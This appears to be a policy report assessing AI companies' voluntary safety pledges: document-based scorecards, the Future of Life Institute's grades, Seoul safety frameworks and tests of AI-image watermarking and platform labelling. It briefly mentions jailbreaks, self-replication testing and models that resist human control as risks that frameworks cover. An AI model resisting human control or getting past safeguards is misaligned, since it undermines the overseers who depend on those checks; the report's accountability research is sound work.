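| Guard unreleased model weights | 3 | 17% | 0 | 11 |

Companies reported far more about what their new models could do than about their safety, a difference that the average score for this category doesn't show. All 16 described their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise them. Only five published safety evaluations that satisfied the scorers, and only five published the results of adversarial tests. Cohere, for instance, had tested its model for toxic and biased language but reported nothing on severe dangers such as weapons.

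### Two averages to treat with care

Wang and colleagues give the average score for protecting model weights as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The higher figure can't be right, because they also say that eleven of the 16 companies scored zero and none got full marks. The other five could have scored at most two of the three points each, or ten of a possible 48 in total (20.8%). Amazon and Google scored one point each, and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI scored two each. Their total of eight points is 16.7%, which matches the abstract.

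The higher figure includes three points for Palantir, a data-analysis company. The scorers gave it full marks automatically because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models and so had no frontier model weights to protect. The lower figure is the better measure of how many companies showed that they protect their weights.

The 17% figure is weak evidence of how well the weights are protected, because a company with excellent defences that it does not discuss would get the same score as a company with none. IBM and Salesforce, for example, both sell services for detecting disloyal staff, but they scored zero because they had not said that they used these services to protect their own models.

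The 92% for marking AI-made content, by contrast, is too high, because it includes automatic full marks for the eight companies that had nothing to mark. The eight that made audio or image models averaged about 84%, which is still the best result for any promise. Six of those eight sit on the steering committee of a coalition that sets an industry standard for labelling content. Apple, the exception, got no points because it had given no evidence of labelling AI-made images, though it had said it intended to.

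These automatic points raise some companies' totals considerably. Cohere, whose flagship models produce only text, scored 13 out of 30, or 43%. Without the four indicators on marking content, it would have nine out of 26, or 35%. Palantir scored 14 out of 30, or 47%, but half of those points were automatic. It earned the other seven on the 23 indicators that applied to it, or 30%. Anthropic also got the four points for marking content automatically, but removing them lowers its score only from 80% to 77%. Without the automatic points for these two promises that went to companies without the relevant models, the 16 companies together met just under 50% of the remaining indicators.

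It would have been fairer to mark these indicators "not applicable" and leave them out of the total. But the problem began with the pledge, in which a data-analysis firm and a frontier developer made essentially the same promises. Wang and colleagues recommend writing promises for each company or for each role in the industry. They cite a similar approach in the White House's 2024 pledge on sexual abuse images, in which Meta and Microsoft took on different duties because they run different platforms.

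### What earned a point

Salesforce said that it had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, but the scorers gave it no points for red-teaming. It had not said which dangers its own staff looked for, and it had given too little detail about the external exercises to show that they were properly organised. Cohere got a point for taking part in an event called the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. A reader who saw only the scores would probably conclude that Cohere had tested its models more thoroughly, but nothing in the evidence supports that.

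Wang and colleagues scored the vaguest promises most generously. They gave Meta a point for protecting children because it works with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two organisations that fight child sexual exploitation, though they note that the encryption on Meta's platforms also prevents the detection of such exploitation. The White House had not explained what protecting children meant, so they decided to credit any constructive step, even by a company whose other conduct worked against that goal. This policy treats companies equally, but it lets a partnership announcement count for more than what happens on the company's own services.

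The scorers were stricter when a company's documents did not match the words of the pledge. OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee but did not get the point for empowering "trust and safety teams" because its documents did not mention such a team. It also lost a point for listing the forbidden uses of its models but not the appropriate ones.

Eight of the companies had given their own accounts of how they were keeping the promises, and the researchers did not always accept them. Meta claimed to have shared information about risks by publishing details of its models. Wang and colleagues gave it no credit for that under information sharing, because they counted only what companies shared beyond their public statements. They preferred Anthropic's approach of listing every commitment on a web page beside the actions it had taken. Readers can use such a list to start checking the company's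 claims, though it does not prove that the company kept its promises.

### What companies told journalists

In July 2024, MIT Technology Review had already asked seven companies some of the same questions for its first-anniversary article, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the replies contained less evidence of progress on sharing information, rewarding outsiders and reporting publicly than on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research.

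An interview can reveal information that a company has not published. Transformer reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the pledge names this danger. Meta replied that it did not test for self-replication specifically but did assess whether its models could carry out cyberattacks autonomously, which could be seen as a precursor. Meta's reply is consistent with the later scores, in which only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for covering every listed danger.

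The two inquiries are harder to reconcile on bug bounties. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that OpenAI's scheme excluded problems with its models, and that the schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Wang and colleagues, using evidence from up to five months later, gave OpenAI and Microsoft both points for bounties, and Google and Meta one each. Some of the companies may have widened their schemes in the meantime, or a narrow scheme may have been enough to earn a point. Stein-Perlman thought the promise was so vague that a bounty excluding many problems with models "arguably complies".

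Overall, he thought most companies were technically keeping most of the promises, but often weakly. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, was frustrated that companies could claim thorough red-teaming without telling the public what they had tested for or found. Journalists can question companies about this, but they usually can't check the answers.

### Scoring openness itself

Wang and colleagues took their method from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford University first published in October 2023. The index has 100 indicators, which cover the data and computing power used to build a model and the model's abilities, risks, distribution and effects on society.

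Public documents are much better evidence for this index than for a study of promises. A developer that does not publish where its training data came from has failed to be transparent, whatever it does in private. However, a high score does not mean that the model is safe.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. It grades how responsibly companies develop and release AI, and counts voluntary pledges as only part of the evidence. The first edition, published in November 2024, covered six companies. The fourth, from July 2026, covers nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

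The institute's staff gather this evidence from company documents, press reports, standard safety tests and a survey of 35 questions. Seven outside experts then grade the companies in six areas:

- risk assessment
- current harms
- safety frameworks
- existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities
- governance and accountability
- information sharing

Not every expert grades every area, and each can decide how much weight to give an indicator. The institute converts the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them within each area and then across the six areas. It does not disclose individual experts' grades.

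The table compares the results with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which had eight companies, 35 indicators and eight reviewers.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 |
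| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | |

OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03, to just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, but its letter grade stayed the same. The institute's table of results gives OpenAI a C, while the text above the table gives it a C+.

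A change of 0.03 could easily come from the graders. If three experts grade an area and one of them lowers a company's grade by one step, such as from B to B−, the company's overall score falls by almost 0.02. Two decisions like that would have been enough to drop OpenAI below a C+. Since the previous edition, two of the eight experts had left the panel and one had joined, and the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use. The lower letter grade is therefore not good evidence that OpenAI became less careful.

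The falls at xAI and DeepSeek are too large to dismiss in this way, but some of the movement in the middle of the table may reflect how much information the graders had. Meta answered the institute's survey in 2026 but not in 2025, and rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI answered in 2025 but not in 2026, and fell from fourth to seventh. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, and the answers supply evidence for others. For example, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, but other companies could give details of theirs in the survey. xAI's grade for governance, which covers whistleblowing, fell from D to F, and its grade for information sharing fell from C to D. It already had an F for current harms, so its reported failures there, including sexualised images of minors made with its chatbot Grok, do not account for the drop.

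Answering the survey can also expose a company to criticism. OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing fitted in with its staff's use of new models. It said this testing had finished only after some period of broad internal use, and the institute told it to assess such risks earlier. A company that said nothing could not receive that criticism. OpenAI still came first for risk assessment.

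### Mistral's objection and the institute's own cause

Mistral, a French developer that publishes the weights of its models, came last. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral complained that the index penalises open models. It said its customers decide how to adapt and use a model and can add the safety controls they need. It also said open models check the power of a few companies that decide in private what is safe for everyone else.

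The objection is partly valid. One indicator covers whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is close to impossible once people have the weights. Another is scored on whether outside experts get access before release, so Mistral gets no obvious credit for letting anyone examine a model afterwards. But Mistral could publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy without changing how it releases models, and it had published neither. It also did not answer the survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai also release open models, and all three scored higher than Mistral.

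The institute is also an advocate on AI risk. Axios notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several members of its panel share its concerns. One panellist, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, warned a UN conference about AI at about the time the grades came out. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff" when he announced the grades.

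These views affect what the index measures. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company has endorsed a statement that the institute issued in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. A company that disagrees with that policy, perhaps for good reasons, loses credit in a category meant to measure openness.

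Existential safety makes up a sixth of the overall score, and no company got better than a D+ for it. Without that area, Anthropic's average would be about 2.9, a B−. The institute's decision to include it lowers the industry's scores overall but doesn't change the order of the top three companies. Someone who thinks loss of control is the most important danger could reasonably argue that a sixth is too little.

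Wang and colleagues ranked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the same order as the institute did, except that the first two were reversed. The institute's views are therefore less likely to have produced the ranking, although both projects relied partly on the same kinds of company documents, which could have misled them in the same way.

### Hidden conduct, gestures and causes

The two projects treated undisclosed information differently. Wang and colleagues gave no points for undisclosed protection of model weights, whereas the Future of Life Institute does not grade the subject at all, because companies so rarely disclose it. The institute's grades therefore don't penalize a company for poor security of its model weights. The institute also admits that it has to assume official company reports are true, which is a lot to assume when a developer is describing its own safety.

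Documents are much more reliable evidence of whether a company published something it had promised, such as a safety framework, than of what its staff do each day. Some of the institute's reviewers raised the grades of companies without a safety framework because those companies had signed safety commitments. If graders count a signature as good conduct, their grades cannot be used to test whether signing improves conduct.

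Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed the pledge, and scored them only once, so even if every document were accurate, the scores could not show that the pledge had changed anything. Their automated search also covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first signing, so a company could earn a point for something it was already doing.

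The Future of Life Institute's index includes two companies that did not sign the Seoul commitments, Alibaba and DeepSeek. In summer 2026 Alibaba scored higher than xAI, and DeepSeek scored higher than Mistral, although xAI and Mistral had both signed. Nine companies are too few for a firm conclusion. Chinese law also requires developers to label AI-made content and report incidents, which the institute said in 2025 gave the Chinese companies an advantage on some indicators.

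Scores might still influence companies by embarrassing them. Wang and colleagues cite research on an older index, which rated telecommunications and technology companies on users' rights. The research found that the scores gave campaigners clear and newsworthy information, but this does not mean that the companies changed. Tegmark told Axios that his institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and pointed out that more than half the companies now take part. Five of the eight companies answered it in 2025, and five of nine in 2026.

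## Studies of the safety frameworks promised in Seoul

The safety framework is the easiest of the Seoul promises to check, because it had a deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025, and anyone can see whether a company has published one. Most signatories have, but researchers have had to read the documents clause by clause to find out how much the companies committed to.

### Who published a framework

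METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, worked with Anthropic on the first safety framework in 2023. It also keeps a public list of companies that have published one. The table compares METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shortly after the Paris deadline with METR's list in December 2025.

| | After the deadline | December 2025 |
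|---|---|---|
| **Published, original 16** | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (draft) | The same ten |
| **Published, later joiners** | Magic | Magic, Nvidia |
| **Published something else** | IBM, Samsung | IBM, Samsung |
| **Published nothing** | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, 01.AI, MiniMax, Nvidia | The same, except Nvidia |

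Ten of the original 16 signatories therefore met the deadline, or nine without xAI, which had only a draft and finished its framework in August 2025. Nvidia, which had signed only days before the summit, was at most a few weeks late, since METR's *Common Elements* (2025) included its framework in March.

The list of companies without a framework has hardly changed since. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised in spring 2026) lists the same six companies. Mistral still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute graded the company in July 2026.

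Counts of the signatories that failed to keep the pledge differ mainly because of IBM and Samsung. IBM summarised how it already governs AI without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung wrote one for AI that runs on devices such as phones. METR puts these two in a separate category and names six signatories as having failed. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) counts every signatory without a proper framework as having failed, which brings its total to eight of the 20.

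The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, applied a stricter test, grading the original 16 companies on whether they had publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment. Nine days after the deadline, it announced that ten had not, including Meta and xAI, which had both published something (The Midas Project, 2025). Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten of the 16 published a framework, but some of those ten still fell short on this test.

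### The Chinese signatories

Zhipu signed in Seoul, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025. All three made the same promises as the Western companies, but Zhang and colleagues found that none had published a framework. Of the other 17 signatories, only three had published nothing.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, also signed domestic safety commitments under the state-backed China AI Industry Alliance. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix the weaknesses they found. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the wording closely followed the Seoul text on red-teaming, transparency and internal organisation. It suggested that global practices might converge if more Chinese firms signed in Paris. Two more did sign, but neither has produced the safety framework that was due.

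In July 2025, an updated version of the domestic pledge added five signatories and a promise to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields". Stelling and colleagues looked for public frameworks resulting from the December pledge and found none.

Also in July 2025, the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework for other developers, including these companies, to adopt. It has "yellow lines", at which a developer should add protections and oversight, and "red lines", at which the developer may have to restrict further development or release. A model crosses one red line if it makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread. A developer can test for this with existing sets of biology questions.

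Chinese developers may be doing more safety work than they publish. DeepSeek, which didn't sign the Seoul commitments, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking without releasing the results, and a Concordia survey found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published any results of risk evaluations. Since 2023, Chinese law has also required developers of many public chatbots to register them and pass a security assessment before launch. That assessment deals mostly with content, discrimination and individual rights, so it doesn't replace a plan for handling a model that can help make a weapon, but it may explain where the companies put their effort.

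### From a test result to a response

Most frameworks consist of what the writer Holden Karnofsky called "if-then commitments," which require certain safeguards to be in place if a model has a certain capability. Karnofsky thought the advantage of such a rule was that people could agree on it even if they disagreed about whether the danger was close.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices (anyone with a basic technical background in the subject) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same person could do with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date keeps this baseline from rising as chatbots gradually improve.

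Suppose OpenAI runs the test described earlier, in which 12 of 40 novices produce a workable plan with the model and 3 of 40 without it. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which judges whether the model has reached High. If it has, OpenAI may keep developing the model under tighter security but may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Staff describe the planned safeguards in a second report. The group then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. Leadership can accept any remaining risk and can decide without the group, though the board may overrule leadership.

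A higher level, "Critical", applies to a model that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a biological weapon from start to finish without a human. At that level OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing the model, and it has promised to halt development if necessary.

The procedure is clear, but its outcome depends on two judgments. OpenAI has not said how many extra successes out of 40 would be "meaningful", or how well a filter must work to "sufficiently" reduce the risk. If nine extra novices succeeded, two honest committees could disagree about whether the rule applied.

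Companies sometimes act on these rules. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a weapons threshold, so it applied its next level of protection as a precaution. It guarded the model's weights more closely and made the safeguards harder to get around.

### What the 12 frameworks contain

METR checked the 12 published frameworks for nine elements. All 12 describe safeguards for released models, some kind of accountability and a way of updating the framework. Fewer include the elements that would restrain a company.

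Nine frameworks have capability thresholds. By METR's reading, Cohere, Naver and Nvidia have none, although all three companies signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to set thresholds. Nine frameworks have conditions for stopping a release and eight have conditions for stopping development. The Seoul signatories promised thresholds and both kinds of stopping condition, but in December 2025 only six of the 20 had a document with all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic has since withdrawn its promise to pause on its own.

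METR recorded only whether each framework contained an element, so a firm promise counts the same as a heavily qualified one. The frameworks also cover different dangers. Google DeepMind's covers five, including models that manipulate people and models that resist human control. G42's covers only cyberattacks and biological weapons, and Meta's adds only chemical weapons. Cohere's concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. It explicitly leaves out self-replicating models, arguing that research into how likely they are is still immature. That is a reasonable position for a company to argue, but it differs from what governments had in mind at Seoul.

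### Scoring the frameworks on 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the French nonprofit SaferAI, went further and scored the quality of the promises. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and applied them to the 12 frameworks as they stood in October 2025. One criterion is whether a company says how much harm it is prepared to risk, perhaps as a number of deaths or a sum of money. Scores range from 0% for not mentioning a subject to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and "we will" scores higher than "we may consider".

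The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions. The last column of this table shows what a company would score if it copied the best provision that any of the 12 had written on each criterion.

| Dimension | Median | Highest score | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
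| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **Anthropic, 34%** | **54%** |

OpenAI came second overall with 33%, followed by G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere was last with 8%. The first version of the study, from December 2025, gave Anthropic 35% and put the combined score at 52%. Stelling and colleagues call risk analysis the industry's weakest area. The typical company did about as badly at identifying risks, but the companies' best provisions combined score lowest on analysis.

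No company says how likely a disaster would have to be before it was unacceptable. xAI aims to prevent misuse that causes more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but neither says whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of such harm would be too high. Nine of the 12 companies scored zero for looking for kinds of danger they had not already listed, and the other three scored no more than 10%. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%.

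One researcher scored three of the dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed the results. A weakness of the scores is that no two people scored the same dimension independently, so there is no rate of agreement like the one Wang and colleagues reported for the White House pledges. However, the team published its reasons for every score, which run to more than 100,000 words, so a company can dispute them.

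The study discloses that SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework. G42 came third. It scored 90% for having a management committee on AI risk, where no other company scored more than 25%, and it had the highest score for outside audits. Some of that 75% for governance therefore comes from a document that the graders' organisation helped write.

### One clause, before and after

Stelling and colleagues' main concern about the wording is that an outsider often cannot tell what would count as breaking a promise. For example, Google DeepMind's framework has a clause on updating the *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough to use. In version 2.0, Google said that it "will" update the safety case through red-teaming and new work on how people might misuse the model. In version 3.0, from September 2025, Google changed this to say that safety cases "may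 be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring".

Under the old wording, if users found a way past a model's safeguards a month after launch and Google left its safety case unchanged, an auditor with access to the company's records could have called that a breach. Under the new wording, Google could reply that nobody had thought an update necessary. Even if the records showed that somebody had, Google only "may" make an update under the clause, so nothing it did or failed to do would clearly break it.

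Google made some of its thresholds vaguer in the same revision. One had applied to models that could substantially speed up AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The new text keeps "substantially" but drops the example. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places between its draft and final version, and removed a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. These changes don't prove that either company became less careful, since a company can simplify a document while doing the same work. But neither company clearly justified its changes, so outsiders could not tell whether its practices had changed too.

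Some clauses also depend on what competitors do. The version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI scored said the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival had developed the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection. Meta's thresholds apply to a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a similar model from another developer could put Meta's out of scope. Judging whether either company had kept its word would therefore require knowing how dangerous its rivals' models were. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, defends flexibility here, arguing that a fixed threshold could put a careful company at a disadvantage. That may be so, but if several companies have such clauses, one careless developer can lower the standard for all of them.

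### Is it fair to compare AI with aviation?

A company with a low score could object that the test is unfair because frontier AI is a young industry and the disasters in question have not happened. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power developed their methods over decades, often by studying accidents, and they can count how often a part fails. Stelling and colleagues themselves describe their criteria as an aspiration rather than something companies could achieve now.

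One reply is that AI developers may not get the chance to learn in the same way. The damage from Chernobyl was catastrophic but stayed within a region, and other nuclear operators could study what had gone wrong. A pandemic started with a model's help would spread further. A reactor's hazards also stay much the same from year to year, while new models keep gaining abilities. Another reply is that most of the gap has nothing to do with aviation, because the median company could triple its score by copying clauses that other AI companies have already published.

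These replies are more convincing on some dimensions than on others. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit. The field's youth is a poor excuse for these gaps, because a company doesn't need new science to appoint a risk officer or have internal auditors check its work, as banks do.

The objection is much stronger when applied to setting limits. Stelling and colleagues' example of a proper limit is a less than 1% chance per year of causing over $500 million in damage. A company could write down such a limit now, but nobody knows how to measure whether a new model meets it, and a made-up number might reassure people more than it should. Some people also argue that rigid rules can distort a company's assessment of risk, because staff who know that a certain finding will stop a launch have a reason not to make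 it.

The combined score of 54% probably also overstates what companies could easily achieve. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from a company outside the five with the most capable models. A company that is unlikely to build a dangerous model soon can easily promise strict measures for one.

### Written rules and daily work

These studies can show what a company has committed to, but not whether its staff follow the document. xAI, for instance, got credit for a commitment to share test results, although it released Grok 4 without a model card. A company could also score well with a threshold so high that no model would reach it in time, because SaferAI checked whether the commitments existed, not whether they would work.

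The choice of evidence can change the ranking. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study because Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on how disasters might happen and on monitoring after release. AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard, draws on broader evidence and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI's ranking is the better guide to which of the two has made promises that others could hold it to, but it is not a reliable guide to which company is safer.

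The documents also change quickly, so the texts have to be compared again with each new version. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. METR's *Published company policies* lists five later versions, up to 3.4, all from 2026.

Companies may also have a growing reason to write less into their frameworks. California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so any firm commitment could lead to a lawsuit. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed promises create this risk, but reply that frameworks are meant to make companies accountable. Lawyers may still advise companies to use noncommittal wording.

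## Checks of products and launches against the promises

Outsiders can check some promises without access to a company's internal information. They can make a picture with the company's product and look for the mark it promised to add, or count the days between a model's release and the publication of its safety report.

### How an AI-made picture carries a mark

Suppose someone uses an image generator to fake a photograph of a flood in their town. The generator might add a *visible watermark*, such as a logo in the corner, which anyone can see but can also crop out.

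An *invisible watermark* is a pattern of tiny changes to an image's pixels that people don't notice and only the right detection software can find. Google calls its version SynthID. Because the pattern is in the image itself, it can survive copying and compression, though heavy editing may destroy it.

*Signed metadata* is a record stored in the same file as the picture. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under this standard, the generator records which tool made the picture and adds a cryptographic signature. If someone later changes the record or the picture, the signature no longer matches. The group calls these records Content Credentials.

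However, a forger can delete the record, which *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) describes as a fundamental issue with the approach. People also delete it by accident. A screenshot is a new file without the old record, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that videos from OpenAI's Sora kept their credentials when a user clicked the download button but lost them when the user right-clicked and saved. Intact credentials also don't prove that a picture is truthful. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that they give a file's history, so a camera could correctly sign a photograph of a staged scene.

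A social media platform can read these marks and put a *label* on the post, or let the person posting declare that AI made the picture. The label is part of the platform's page, so it disappears if someone saves the picture and posts it elsewhere. A reader sees a label based on a mark only if the generator adds the mark, the mark survives, and the platform checks for it and shows the label.

### Which image generators add marks

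In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 widely used image generators. They asked each for a picture of a PhD student and for an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files and the companies' documentation for evidence of marking.

Nineteen generators (38%) used a machine-readable mark, but five of these marked only some of their pictures. Nine put a visible mark on the deepfake, but five of these let users remove it, for example by paying for a subscription. That left four generators (8%) with a visible mark that users could not remove.

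Large developers did much better than small ones. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Adobe's Firefly, Microsoft's Bing Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio all used machine-readable marks, and all five belong to companies that signed the White House pledge. But models whose pictures were marked on the developer's own site often produced unmarked ones on other websites. When the researchers ran Stability AI's models through the standard tool on Hugging Face, they found no marks.

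The researchers may have missed some marks. Meta, for instance, says it adds an invisible watermark but has not released the detector, so outsiders can't check. Some apps had no download button, and saving the picture another way may have removed its metadata.

### Which platforms show the labels

In May 2024 TikTok promised to label AI content automatically, even if it came from another company's tool, provided the file had Content Credentials. Fortune (2024) named OpenAI among the companies whose content this would cover. LinkedIn and Meta also said in 2024 that they would use the credentials to label content.

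Journalists have tested such promises by posting AI content themselves. Reporters posted one Sora video on eight platforms for The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Indicator, a publication about digital deception, made hundreds of posts on five platforms in 2025 and repeated the test for *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. Academics then ran a similar test on four platforms in September 2026 (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, *Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026).

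| Test | What the testers posted | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video, on eight platforms | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% overall; the best platform, Pinterest, 55% |
| Indicator, 2026 | Over 200 images and videos, on five platforms | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files from ten AI tools, in 59 uploads | 61% overall; from 41% on X to 82% on Instagram |

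Only YouTube labeled the video in the Washington Post's test. Users had to open the video's description to find the label, which said "altered or synthetic" without mentioning AI. All eight platforms had removed the Content Credentials. OpenAI said it added credentials to every Sora video, but the reporters found that the version of Sora for software developers did not add them.

In Indicator's 2025 test, Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said labelling would improve over time. In a second test, every platform except Instagram had improved.

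Instagram came last in Indicator's second test and first in the academics' test. It may have improved between the two, but the tests also differed. Indicator used only tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and found that the result depended partly on the upload device. The academics posted just 17 files on Instagram, all from one account. Neither result is a reliable estimate of how much AI content Instagram labels.

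More than two years after its promise, TikTok labelled neither the image nor the video that the academics had made with OpenAI's tools, although both files had valid Content Credentials. It did label files from Gemini and Grok, which also had them, so it must be able to read at least some credentials.

These tests are easier for the platforms than real life, because a deceptive user may remove the marks before posting. The 2026 audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, which is not yet peer-reviewed, therefore also examined posts by other people. The researchers found 400 posts by searching for subjects such as war, floods and Trump, and identified 43 deepfakes among them. Of these, 14 (33%) had a platform's label. The researchers counted a post as AI-made only when they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes.

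Platforms have reason to be cautious, since a wrong label can discredit a genuine photograph. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when the platform had labelled human-made work as AI. The risk of wrong labels is a good reason not to guess from a picture's appearance, but it doesn't justify ignoring a signed record from the company whose tool made the picture.

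Incomplete labelling may also do some harm. Several studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues review suggest that once people are used to labels, they are more likely to believe misleading AI content that doesn't have one.

The higher figures from September 2026 are weak evidence that the voluntary pledges are working, because companies also had a legal reason to improve. EU rules on marking AI content began to apply on 2 August 2026, though systems already on the market had four more months to comply.

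### Why the scores from documents were so much higher

In the study of company documents, marking AI content was the best-kept White House promise, averaging about 84% among companies that made audio or images. Results from the product tests are much worse, mainly because the tests cover a later stage. Wang and colleagues scored whether a company had a way to mark its audio and images, offered a tool to recognise its own content, and worked with others on standards. None of their four indicators covered whether social media users saw a label.

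OpenAI could therefore deserve its points for marking a video even if TikTok then ignored the mark. Google both marks AI content and runs a platform, YouTube, that labels it. The Future of Life Institute praised Google's "strong watermark protection" in July 2026, but YouTube labelled only about half of the content in Indicator's second test. Both findings can be right, because Google marks content well but labels it inconsistently.

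Companies also got some of their credit on paper for belonging to relevant organisations. Meta sits on the steering committee of the C2PA and, according to *AI Watermarking* (2026), has said it intends to put the group's metadata in its AI images. Indicator found that Meta did not seem to be doing so for content from its meta.ai site. The academics' test picture from Meta AI also had only ordinary, unsigned metadata.

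The White House said the promise was meant to ensure that users know when content is AI-generated, and the product tests are the better evidence of whether they do. But the companies promised to develop marking systems, and most of them did. A developer without a social network can't make anyone display the marks. The promise was therefore largely kept as written, but many users still got no warning.

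Companies have also fulfilled parts of the pledge late. In October 2025, OpenAI's detector for Sora videos was for internal use only. AI Productivity reports that OpenAI announced a public checking tool on 19 May 2026, almost three years after signing the pledge.

### The Munich accord on elections

On 16 February 2024, technology companies at the Munich Security Conference announced a pledge about deceptive AI content in that year's elections. *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (Munich Security Conference, 2024) noted that more than 40 countries would vote that year. The 27 signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X.

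The companies made eight promises. They said they would develop tools such as watermarks, assess their models for election risks, detect deceptive content, respond to it (for example with labels), work with one another, consult outside experts, publish their policies and educate voters. Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center told PBS that the language was weaker than one might have expected, but that the companies had their own interest in keeping their tools from being used for election fraud.

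A year later, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that campaigns for voting rights, published an assessment of what the companies had done, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It draws on three occasions when companies could report progress: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update for the accord's website that September, and the center's own questions in December. While 85% gave Warner some information, fewer than half responded on each of the other occasions. Only six responded every time: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

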